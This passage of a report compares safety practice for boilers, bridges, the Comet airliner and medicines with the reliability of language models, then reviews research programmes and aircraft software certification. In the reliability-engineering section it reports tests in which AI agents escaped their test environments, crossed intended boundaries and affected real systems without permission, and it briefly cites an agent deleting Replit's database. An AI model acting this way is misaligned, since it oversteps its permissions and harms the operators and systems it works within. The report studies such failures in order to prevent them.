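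The 1852 law was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and the working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They also licensed engineers. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it.

Langlois and colleagues estimated how many miles passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. Their figures imply that explosions rose from 4 in 1825 to 10 in 1851, but travel grew 36-fold, so the risk per mile fell steeply.

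| Period | Average explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 |
| 1847–1851 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 |

If the earlier trend had continued, the average for 1853 to 1860 would have been about 6.4. The strict law therefore seems to have cut explosions by more than half. The 1838 law had no measurable effect.

Most of the improvement came before the strict law. Langlois and colleagues attribute it to many small changes in boilers and pumps, and to a decline in boats with many part-owners, which gave the remaining owners more reason to supervise their crews. They also suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation. That is possible, but their statistical model can't test the idea because it doesn't measure how many engineers knew about the research. The data also stop in 1860, before the boilers of the overcrowded steamboat *Sultana* exploded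 in April 1865 and more than 1,100 people died.

### Design margins in France and inspection in Britain

France regulated boilers in 1823, before any had exploded there. According to Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, this was possible because France had only about 200 steam engines. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament first considered regulating them. Applying a new standard to all of them was impractical, and exempting the old ones would have been unfair to buyers of new ones.

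In 1828 a French official circular set the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d is the diameter in centimetres, and n is the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed a wall 10.2 millimetres thick. French engineers used a safety factor of ten, so that a boiler would still be strong enough after years of wear. They didn't have to predict exactly how it would decay, as long as the decay did not use up the margin.

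British steam users preferred a safety factor of five and relied on inspection. In 1855 a group in Manchester founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, and insurance companies soon offered inspections too. The insurers based their premiums mainly on the age of the boiler, because they thought wear caused more explosions than bad design.

According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, explosions of boilers on land killed about 21 people a year in the 1840s and 71 a year in the 1860s, but only about 33 a year from 1881 to 1885, even though steam use had grown enormously. Regulation cannot explain why deaths began to fall around 1870, because the first general law on these boilers dates from 1882 and only provided for inquiries after explosions. Inspection probably helped, but in 1870 it covered fewer than one boiler in five. Bartrip also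 lists stronger steel, machine riveting, better medical care and a law that made employers liable for injuries as factors.

In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson, though the US had only about twice Britain's population. In March of that year, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58. Massachusetts then wrote detailed boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of a code that other states could adopt. It covered materials, wall thickness, riveting and safety valves. By then, engineers had been building high-pressure boilers for more than a century.

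### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson argues that software in the early 1990s was in a similar position to boilers in the early 1800s. Engineers were inventing tools and methods faster than anyone could find out whether they worked, and operators got the blame for accidents that bad design had made likely.

One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers left out the hardware interlocks that such machines usually had and relied on software checks. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and some died. The manufacturer eventually installed hardware safety devices. A hospital that replaced its fixed dose limits with a language model would repeat the designers' mistake.

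Leveson recommends keeping critical systems simple and adding complexity slowly while the science is incomplete. She praises a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code, which analysts could check thoroughly, and criticises the 100,000 lines at Britain's Sizewell B plant. Sizewell B has now run for three decades without a nuclear accident, but this is weak evidence about its software because a reactor seldom needs an emergency shutdown and the plant also has a hard-wired backup.

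Leveson considers Elihu Thomson's approach to dangerous technology more practical than that of Watt and Thomas Edison. Thomson designed safety devices for high voltage and argued that they would help a company compete. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam and Edison against high-voltage electricity, but they only delayed these technologies. Leveson does not ask engineers to stop inventing until the theory is ready.

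She also writes that safe high-pressure engines needed a deeper scientific foundation. The history of boilers supports this only in part. The early valves and plugs failed partly because nobody understood the boilers they were meant to protect. But the separate water pump, the thick walls of French boilers and the annual pressure test reduced the danger, and none required a complete understanding of how boilers explode.

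### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed even though its designers had a good theory of how the cables and deck of a suspension bridge share a steady load. This theory, called deflection theory, indicated that decks could be much lighter and slimmer than earlier engineers had thought. The bridge's main span was 2,800 feet long, but its deck was only 39 feet wide and 8 feet deep. It opened in July 1940, and on 7 November a wind of about 42 miles an hour twisted the deck until it broke, though no people died.

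Investigators found that the bridge could have withstood all the steady forces that engineers normally considered. The designers had missed the effect of the bridge's own movement. When the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and above a certain wind speed the altered flow pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Whether the twisting died out depended on a simple balance:

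energy lost per twist = energy the structure absorbs − energy the wind adds

When the result is negative, each twist is larger than the one before. If each were 2 percent larger than the last, the twists would double in size after 35 twists.

Wind wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but by the 1930s most designers treated it as a steady sideways push. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers tested models in wind tunnels. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has a wider deck with deep, open trusses that let the wind through. Wind-tunnel tests made long bridges safer while researchers were still arguing about the details of the collapse.

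This case shows the risk of relying on an incomplete theory. Heavier decks had protected older bridges against a danger that deflection theory left out, and engineers who trusted the theory designed lighter decks that lacked this protection. A company could make the same mistake with a language model if it used an accurate theory of the model's average error to justify removing safeguards against rare errors.

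### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, although nobody had found the actual cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

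Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. The cabin split after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 real flights the aircraft had made before the test. A crack had spread from the corner of an opening in the fuselage. The two aircraft that crashed had made about 1,290 and 900 flights.

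Engineers had studied metal fatigue for about a century, and William Fairbairn, who founded the Manchester boiler association, was one of the pioneers. But de Havilland had underestimated the stress at the corners of the openings, and its own test had been misleading. A section of cabin had survived at least 16,000 simulated flights, but the company had already pressurised that section to about twice the normal level to check its strength. This had slightly stretched the metal around the openings, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers.

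The test therefore overestimated the aircraft's safe life more than tenfold, because the tested section was not equivalent to the production aircraft. Similarly, a language model trained on questions like those in a safety test may pass the test and still fail on the questions that users ask.

After the Comet crashes, aircraft makers began testing complete airframes for fatigue and designing structures so that a single crack would not destroy the aircraft. The National Academies report that by 2022 the risk on commercial jets was so low that someone who flew every day would, on average, have a fatal accident after about 25,000 years. Reaching that level of safety took decades of accidents and public investigations.

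The National Academies also point out that people tolerate more risk in the early years of a technology, and give the Wright brothers as an example. But the Wrights chose to risk their own lives, while a patient whose doctor uses a language model may not know the model is involved.

### Medicines

Medicine is the best precedent for relying on trials without knowing the mechanism. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main effect only in 1971. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in patients with tuberculosis. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients given the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given only bed rest. Doctors could see that the drug worked, although they did not know how it attacked the bacteria.

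Such trials became mandatory only after many deaths and injuries. In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, and the following year Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Around 1960 thalidomide, which many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In 1962 Congress also required companies to show in controlled studies that a drug worked.

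Researchers did not identify the main protein through which thalidomide causes birth defects until 2010. By then, testing and restrictions had protected patients for nearly half a century. This is strong evidence that a field can control a danger before it understands it. However, medicines also go through laboratory and animal tests that eliminate many harmful compounds before any person takes them, so an approval can have science behind it even when the mechanism is unknown.

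Trials can also miss harms that appear late. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a long trial comparing it with a placebo led the company to withdraw it in 2004. Of the 1,287 patients who took the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 who took the placebo. Earlier studies had raised suspicions but not settled the question, and millions of people had taken the drug by the time it was withdrawn.

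### The alchemy debate

In a 2017 speech, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. A few days later, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they mainly wanted better experiments, not the additional mathematics that many listeners thought the speech demanded. They complained that researchers too often tried things until they worked or beat a benchmark, whereas a physicist would run controlled experiments to find out why a method works. They asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". This was a request for work like Bache's boiler experiments rather than Carnot's theory of heat engines.

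Rahimi and Recht also corrected one of their examples. A program had failed after a change in how it rounded numbers, and the talk had presented this as evidence that a common training method was unstable. But the change had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. The failure was an ordinary bug, so even experts can mistake an engineering error for a gap in the science.

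LeCun argued that theory usually comes second because theorists prefer simple problems until a complicated one becomes important in practice. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising Watt for not being Carnot. This is a fair defence of inventors, but it doesn't address safety. Watt knew that high-pressure steam was dangerous and refused to use it, and Carnot's theory would not have prevented the explosions. Watt also had some science to draw on. Leveson notes that the chemist Joseph Black, whom he knew, told Watt about his own discoveries on heat.

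*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, makes a third comparison, likening cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. For centuries, people trusted a cipher because they had failed to break it themselves. Modern cryptographers state what an attacker can do, then try to prove that breaking the cipher would require solving a problem they believe to be hard. Cryptography is a better parallel than steam for uses in which someone is trying to make the language model fail, because an attacker looks for the input most likely to work, whereas rust forms on a boiler regardless of which rivet is weakest.

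In April 2018 Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI with civil engineering in his essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He wrote that people put up buildings and bridges long before civil engineering existed, and that some of these structures collapsed with tragic results. He thought society was now building large systems out of data and algorithms in the same way.

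Jordan's main example came from his spouse's pregnancy, when an ultrasound showed white spots that doctors treated as a sign of Down's syndrome. Jordan found that the study behind this rule had used a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the newer machine was picking up harmless spots that the older one could not show. The couple declined a follow-up test that carried a small risk of killing the fetus, and the baby was healthy. Avoiding this problem required someone to check whether a statistical result still applied after the equipment changed, not a new theory of ultrasound. Jordan called for a new branch of engineering that would make such checks routine.

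By 2026, events had largely supported LeCun's view of invention. Simon and colleagues write that developers still find most training methods by trial and error and rarely use theory in their daily work. Even so, language models have improved enormously since 2017. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples too, but they emphasise that the theories that followed led to better designs. Researchers have also begun to run more of the experiments Rahimi wanted, such as repeated tests of agents and forecasts of rare harmful answers.

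The disagreement about safety remains, and it matters more now that hospitals and armed forces use language models. The boiler, aircraft and drug cases support the view that people can reduce harm before they have a full theory, but not that this happens quickly or by itself.

### How language models differ from boilers and aircraft

Boilers spread slowly. Bartrip reports that Boulton and Watt had put up fewer than 500 engines in Great Britain by 1800, after about 20 years of supplying manufacturers. By contrast, the Pentagon's portal for language models gained almost 1.7 million users in about seven months. Rapid spread leaves less time to learn from early failures and to introduce rules while doing so is still easy. France introduced boiler rules at that stage, in 1823, but Britain had already missed its chance.

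A boiler explosion usually destroyed one boiler and whatever stood near it. The Comet airliner is a closer parallel to a language model because every Comet had the same weakness, but there were few of them and airlines could ground them all. A popular model may serve thousands of organisations, some of which could no longer do their work without it. But a supplier can correct a fault for all of them at once, whereas boiler owners had to replace worn plates one boiler at a time.

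Boilers also changed gradually. Rust takes months or years to thin a plate, so an annual inspection could catch most of the decay in time. A language model does not wear out, but each new version needs a new inspection, regardless of how recent the last one was.

The analogy's most serious weakness is that language models have open-ended uses. French officials could write a formula for a boiler's thickness because they knew what load it had to bear. A safety factor of ten means that the boiler can bear ten times that load. Nobody has found a comparable measure of load or strength for a language model that summarises patient records, so an engineer can't make it ten times stronger than necessary. Engineers can still add safety margins around the model, such as a dose limit set well below the dangerous level.

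Researchers have much better access to the systems they study than earlier engineers did. Bache's team had to destroy boilers to study them, and the Comet investigators had to recover wreckage from the sea. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every connection strength and internal signal in a neural network. They can also copy a model that has failed, give it the same input thousands of times, and change one part at a time. They should therefore be able to learn from failures much faster than earlier engineers could, without putting anyone at risk. But Simon and colleagues add that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not lack of access. Customers also rarely get this access, so a hospital investigating a wrong dose may have only the model's input and output text.

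## What basic research is proposed

In 2025 and 2026, several groups published plans for research into the failures of AI in critical systems. They agree that average scores on standard tests are not enough to judge safety, but disagree about what to fund first: new theory, better records of failures, different kinds of model, or engineers who understand both safety and machine learning.

### The National Academies' study

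*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* contains the most detailed plan. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee that wrote it for the National Academies. Of the ten members who stayed to the end, eight came from universities, one from IBM and one from Microsoft. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from advanced AI, supported the work with a $309,441 grant.

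The committee studied physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It left out chatbots and described knowledge as of the end of 2024. It also set aside security and the role of the people who use a system. Both matter a great deal for language models, because in a hospital most of a model's errors can reach a patient only through staff.

The committee concluded that current machine-learning components discount rare events, and that researchers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. It also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

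The National Academies discuss language models only briefly. They call them "not yet ready to be used in safety-critical applications" and say that engineers cannot scale up existing verification methods to give meaningful guarantees about them. But the committee sees a use for them in translating plain-language requirements into formal ones. The committee reached its judgement before the Nairobi trials, but those tested a model only as an adviser.

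The committee lists ten research gaps, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| Data | Tools for specifying and collecting training data; public data sets for safety-critical tasks |
| Learning | Algorithms and theory for changing conditions; ways to stop networks relying on coincidental patterns, or at least to detect it |
| Explanation | Ways of explaining predictions that need less expert labour |
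| Uncertainty | General methods for expressing uncertainty about complex predictions, and for calibrating it |
| Verification | Methods that work on larger networks, and new approaches that do not depend on scale |
| Evaluation | Tests of whole systems throughout their lives; measurements and safeguards for particular tasks |

About half of the proposed research is engineering rather than basic science. Researchers would build a different kind of data set, dividing each task into scenarios and specifying how much harm an error could do in each one. They would then train a model to keep the risk tolerable for any plausible mix of scenarios.

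A hypothetical hospital model shows why the mix matters. Suppose it makes a dangerous error for one adult in 10,000 but for one child in 100. If 1 percent of patients are children, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or one in 5,000. In a hospital where half the patients are children, the same model makes a dangerous error about once in 200. Training for the worst mix would push developers to improve the model's performance with children. The committee warns that this can also make a model so cautious that it performs poorly, so it suggests combining several models or switching between them as conditions change.

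### Four qualities the committee wants

The National Academies want researchers to improve four qualities of machine-learning components.

**Uncertainty for each input.** With a reliable measure of a model's uncertainty about a particular patient, an engineer could let the model proceed when the uncertainty was low and call a doctor when it was high. One method the committee describes, conformal prediction, produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one.

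1. A hospital collects 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses that developers did not use in training.
2. For each case, it records the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. It takes the tenth-lowest of these probabilities, for example 0.02, as a threshold.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.02.

If new patients resemble earlier ones, the list of possible diagnoses will include the right one about 99 percent of the time, regardless of how the model works internally. A short list suggests that the model's uncertainty is low, and a long one suggests that a doctor should take over.

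But the guarantee is an average over patients. If 96 percent of patients have common diseases and 4 percent have rare ones, the lists could include the right diagnosis for everyone in the first group and only three-quarters of the second, and the total would still be 99 percent. The method also needs a set of possible answers, and nobody can list every possible discharge summary. Calibration is easier when predictions can be checked quickly. A car that predicts a pedestrian's path can check the prediction within seconds, but a hospital may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

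For language models, progress by 2026 was partial. The Princeton experiments found better calibration in recent models, but their confidence still barely distinguished the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) surveys conventional algorithms that use a model's predictions and have proven performance guarantees, provided the predictions meet a stated condition. None of the work in the survey proves that a particular language model meets such a condition for every input the guarantee covers, and good calibration alone would not be enough to show this.

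**Tracing errors to causes.** Suppose a model recommends a dose that doctors stopped using years ago. If an engineer could trace the error to an outdated guideline in the training text, the developer could correct the text. If the engineer instead found that a system meant for adults had been given a child's record, the hospital could block such records. The committee reports that the size of large models and their training data has so far made such tracing virtually impossible.

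*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes methods that prove facts about a network's internal circuits, but they work only on small models. The intermediate steps a model writes out are not a dependable substitute. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, describes how researchers at Arizona State University trained three networks to find routes through a grid. The most successful had learned from worked examples whose steps the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Text that looks like reasoning may therefore reveal little about how a network reached its answer.

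One proposed area of research is detecting unfamiliar inputs, so that a system could hand cases outside its competence to a person. The National Academies give the example of a drone-racing system that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the system. A useful detector would have warned that the new track was unfamiliar before the first lap.

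Such a detector works only if the network has learned to represent the features that make the new case different, and engineers cannot confirm this before release. Detection is even harder for language models because their training text touches on almost every subject. A referral letter may contain only familiar words and still describe a combination of drugs that the training text never mentioned. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend watching for changes in the numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. This could show that a hospital's letters have changed since last month, but it would not reliably identify an individual letter that the model will misread.

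**Robustness.** With a proof of robustness, an engineer could state which disturbances a component tolerates, such as a certain amount of blur in a scanned form. The committee says that verification methods are orders of magnitude behind the best image-recognition models, and that the usual proofs cover small changes to a picture but not rain or snow. Researchers could train a second network to generate realistic bad weather and verify the image-recognition model against it, but the proof would apply to real weather only as far as the generated weather resembled it. In 2026, the evidence for language models still came mostly from tests. In the Princeton study, rewording the instructions reduced the least robust agent's accuracy by about a quarter.

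### The workshop on safe AI

In February 2025 about 80 researchers and officials met at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss what a science of safe AI should contain. Rajeev Alur organised the workshop, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored it. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), shares people as well as ideas with the National Academies' study. Pappas took part in the workshop, and Open Philanthropy was a partner in the NSF programme behind it. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

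The participants wanted developers to make safety a main design goal from the start, alongside accuracy. They proposed bringing together researchers who study how users interact with AI, machine learning theorists, developers of large models, and specialists in formal verification. Each group would supply something the others lack. For example, a verification specialist can check a requirement only after someone has worked out what patients and doctors need.

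They spent much of their discussion on what "safe" means, distinguishing between keeping a system within set limits, resisting an attacker, and being safe from the users' point of view. They also said that a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. That is a stricter standard than medicine uses, since doctors prescribe some drugs that work for unknown reasons. The standard makes more sense as a warning that a model relying on a coincidental pattern may fail in new conditions.

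Statistical methods for approving treatments assume that the treatment stays the same, but developers may retrain a model as new patients' data arrive. The trials in Nairobi left this problem open, and participants in the health-care discussion asked for methods that would allow retraining without giving up rigorous evaluation.

### A programme from reliability engineering

Pan, Hong and Xie are reliability engineers, and their research programme requires less new science. They start from the rule that a claim of reliability is meaningless without a definition of failure, a stated operating domain and documented evidence. They then adapt methods that engineers already use for machines.

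The first proposal is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail, with the causes, warning signs and safeguards for each. Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels: single components, the agent's cycle of planning and acting, whether the agent stays within its limits, and the wider system of agents and overseers. They apply the method to recent security tests in which agents escaped from their test environments. The agents found a way out through the network, continued past the intended boundary, and affected real systems without permission, while the people running the tests supervised them poorly. Correcting only the model would have left three of these four problems in place.

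The analysis can also find failures in which every part seems to work. In one of the paper's examples, a search tool finds an old maintenance procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A nuclear plant that uses a model to search its documents could look for this failure now, without new theory.

In accelerated testing, engineers make conditions harsher so that failures appear sooner. For language models, testers could run more tasks, insert misleading documents or make tools fail. Electronics engineers do something similar when they heat a chip to age it faster. A standard formula, the Arrhenius equation, gives the speed-up:

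exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here E is the energy barrier of the chemical process that wears out the chip, k is a physical constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures, measured from absolute zero. With a typical barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so a six-week test can produce as much wear as nearly nine years of use.

Nobody has an equivalent formula for language models. If an agent fails ten times as often when half of its documents are misleading, testers have learned how it fails, but not how often it will fail with ordinary documents. Pan and colleagues mainly want these tests to expose weaknesses and check safeguards, which doesn't require a formula. But estimating a failure rate from the tests would require a new scientific result. The statistical forecasts of rare harmful answers are an early attempt at one.

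After release, engineers monitor the system, record each failure, fix its cause and compare failure rates before and after. Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair. They illustrate the method with 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which test cars in California left autonomous mode. Their model is

expected events in a month = miles driven × exp(α + β × month)

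where α sets a company's starting rate and β shows whether the rate is rising or falling.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, could be chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, could be chance |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Its apparent improvement is uncertain because its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simple model assumes. Allowing for this widens the margin of error by a factor of √2.03, or about 1.4. Pan and colleagues conclude that the company should keep monitoring and not report progress.

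A vehicle can leave autonomous mode without crashing, and the rate at which this happens could fall because the routes are easier. Even so, no public collection has comparable records for language-model agents, listing each failure with the number of tasks or tool calls, the model's version and its permissions. Pan and colleagues consider this lack of records the main obstacle to progress. They say engineers can begin without a new statistical method, and advise limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms.

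### Combining networks with explicit logic

Vincent Carchidi of the New Lines Institute thinks better measurement will not be enough, because the models are the wrong kind. Carchidi wants research on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with rules and logic that people write. The network can handle messy language and images, while the logical part can guarantee a correct result within a narrow area.

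The main evidence comes from problems in which a program must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems, but only 23.6 percent of larger ones that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved them all, and its answers were guaranteed to be correct.

This shows the value of a guarantee, but it is weak evidence of what current language models can do, because developers have replaced o1-preview several times since. The comparison also favours the conventional program, since someone had already written each problem in a form it could read. Carchidi goes too far in saying that current research shows no sign of heading towards the necessary reliability. Newer agents in the Princeton study broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, although that is still far from a guarantee.

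In a hospital, a neuro-symbolic system might use a network to read letters and a fixed rule to block penicillin for every patient with a recorded allergy. If the network missed one in 200 of the allergies in the letters, the rule would not protect the patients who had them. The design moves the risk to the step where the network turns text into facts, but this is still an improvement because a clinician can check a recorded allergy much faster than a whole treatment plan.

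Carchidi proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years, starting with $200 million in the first year, as well as a research institute costing $80 million to $100 million over five years. Carchidi responds to the objection that the approach is unproven by arguing that neural networks also looked unpromising when the NSF supported early work on them in the 1980s. This is a good reason to support several approaches, but it doesn't show that this one will succeed.

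### Government research programmes

DARPA, the US defence research agency, is running the most direct test of whether theory can predict the failures of language models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) programme, announced in May 2024, starts from the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system can do, and when and why it will fail. *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) compares this task with building bridges, jets and rockets on mathematical foundations. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the Comet airliner were also designed on mathematical foundations and still failed.

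Some teams develop theories that predict a model's outputs, and others test those predictions on full-sized models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to do this testing, which includes creating difficult problems unlike the usual test questions. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* reports another grant, to work with New York University on making language models robust and accurate.

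This is a good design because a theory has to make its prediction before anyone sees the result. A theory that correctly forecast failures on new kinds of problem would fill the gap that Bengio and colleagues describe and be strong evidence against the claim that nobody can predict such failures.

There is little to judge so far. *MAGNET*, a paper on Kitware's software for the tests, describes the software as an early-stage prototype. A 2026 workshop described in Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* attracted more than 100 papers, which shows interest in the subject but not that any theory has passed the tests. DARPA's page for the programme lists no results. In June 2026 the agency also asked universities what they could contribute to a further programme, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), but this was only a request for information.

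Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans more visibly. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed special AI systems for this. Programme director Nora Ammann says in her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for mathematical proof instead.

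ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme because commercial AI had improved faster than expected. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founder, David Dalrymple, said that many of the abilities ARIA had meant to pay for would soon be developed anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and chose eight cybersecurity projects, although its existing projects on physical systems were to run to completion.

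The tools depend on proofs that can be much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller keeps a power grid near its target frequency, and x is the distance from the target. An AI system might suggest tracking x². If a checker can show that each step of the controller reduces x to at most 80 percent of its previous size, then x² falls to at most 64 percent with each step, and to about 1 percent of its starting value after ten. This holds for every starting point the proof covers. Nobody has to trust the AI system that suggested x², because the checker would reject a bad suggestion. Ammann hopes to train networks to find such quantities for systems too complicated for people to analyse.

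The proof covers a mathematical description of the grid, so it fails if the description leaves out something important. It also requires a precise definition of safety, which is available for a grid's frequency but not for a summary of a patient's record. The move to cybersecurity could still help critical systems. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control send messages over the internet, and a firewall proven correct would make them harder to attack. It would not stop a model inside the firewall from giving an engineer bad advice. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

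### Science or engineering practice

Each plan puts a different shortage first.

| Main shortage | Put first by | What research would provide | Where it would help least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | DARPA | Predictions of when a model will fail | Urgent decisions, while no theory has passed a test |
| Measurement | Pan and colleagues | Failure rates from real use | Failures too rare to count |
| Model design | Carchidi | Guarantees for the parts that follow explicit rules | Tasks for which nobody can write the rules |
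| An engineering discipline | National Academies | Methods and people for building safe systems from imperfect parts | Failures that no safeguard can detect |

Carchidi relies heavily on the National Academies but disagrees with them about using unreliable components. The committee expects engineers to surround such a component with other sensors and safeguards. Carchidi calls it a "nonstarter" to put a component with an unusually high error rate into a critical system, and argues that isolating it enough to make its errors harmless would also remove most of its benefit. This is true of a model that controls a vehicle by itself, but less true of one that screens prescriptions after a pharmacist. Even an imperfect screening model can prevent deaths, and its misses leave patients no worse off if pharmacists stay as careful as before.

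The choice between theory and measurement depends largely on how rare the dangerous failures are. Suppose a hospital group produces two million notes a year with a language model. If one in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, there are 200 a year, enough to study through a careful audit. If the rate is one in 10 million, the group will see one every five years on average. A hundred such groups that shared their records would see 20 a year, so the repository that Pan and colleagues want would make it possible to measure much rarer failures. But if the supplier changed the model every three months, each version would produce only about five errors across all the groups. Combining errors from different versions would require reason to believe that the versions fail in the same way, which would have to be established scientifically.

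Basic research matters most where failures are very rare or conditions change quickly. Organisations could learn a great deal about more common failures with methods they already have.

The main argument that culture and incentives are lacking, more than science, is that developers often don't use the safety practices that already exist. Replit's deleted database is a good example, because separating test data from live data was already ordinary practice. The National Academies point out that machine-learning researchers don't usually write formal specifications or analyse failure modes, and that they concentrate on the performance of single components. The committee wants university courses that teach both machine learning and safety engineering, and independent investigation of accidents and near misses.

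Companies also have reasons to move quickly. Participants in the NSF workshop thought that safety gets less attention in industry because it is hard to make money from, and they wanted governments to fund academic research on it. As academics who depend on such funding, they had an interest in saying so. But ARIA's experience partly fits their argument. Companies produced more capable models without ARIA's help, and the agency moved its money to tools for checking their output.

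The US military rates new technologies on a nine-step scale, whose middle steps are for testing in increasingly realistic conditions. The engineer Mary Cummings, whom Carchidi cites, argues that generative AI skipped those steps. Military drones went through 30 years of research and development before wide use, whereas companies sold generative AI almost as soon as it worked. Customers then had to reorganise their work around weaknesses that nobody had studied properly.

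Incentives also affect what evidence researchers can get. Companies own most of the records of how their systems perform in use, and Pan and colleagues say that researchers struggle to obtain them. A theorist who wants to predict failures in hospitals needs those records as much as a safety engineer does, so an agreement to share them might help the science more than another grant for theory.

A better safety culture also has limits. Diablo Canyon's operator comes from an industry with strict safety habits, and it confined its language model to searching documents. This reduced the danger without any advance in science, but the operator gave up whatever benefits a larger role might have offered. A careful operator that wanted a model to help diagnose a reactor fault would still have to find out how often the model's advice was wrong in situations that had never occurred at the plant.

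## What regulators and certifiers accept as evidence

An operator that wants to give a language model a larger role usually has to persuade a regulator or independent certifier as well as its own engineers. Most of the regulators' and certifiers' rules date from when people wrote all critical software line by line, and they require some evidence that operators can't produce for a language model. But regulators don't ask for a theory of the model. Engineers can instead keep it out of dangerous decisions, use a simpler device to limit what it does, or have it write ordinary software that they can check.

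### How conventional software gets approved

Engineers often draw the process as a V. On the way down, they identify the hazards, write requirements for the whole system, and split these into requirements for each part until programmers can write the code. On the way up, they test each part, then the parts together, then the whole system, against the requirements from the matching stage. The National Academies note that an error costs far less to fix if engineers find it while analysing the requirements.

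Software on board an aircraft follows a standard called DO-178C, which both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept. The manufacturer first works out how bad a failure could be. Level A covers software whose failure could cause a crash, and level E covers software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives to meet, and level D has 26. The main steps are:

1. Engineers write requirements that someone can check.
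2. They link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is suspect, because nobody asked for what it does.
3. Testers derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs.
4. They measure how much of the code the tests exercised.
5. When someone changes the code, engineers use the links to find what they must check again.

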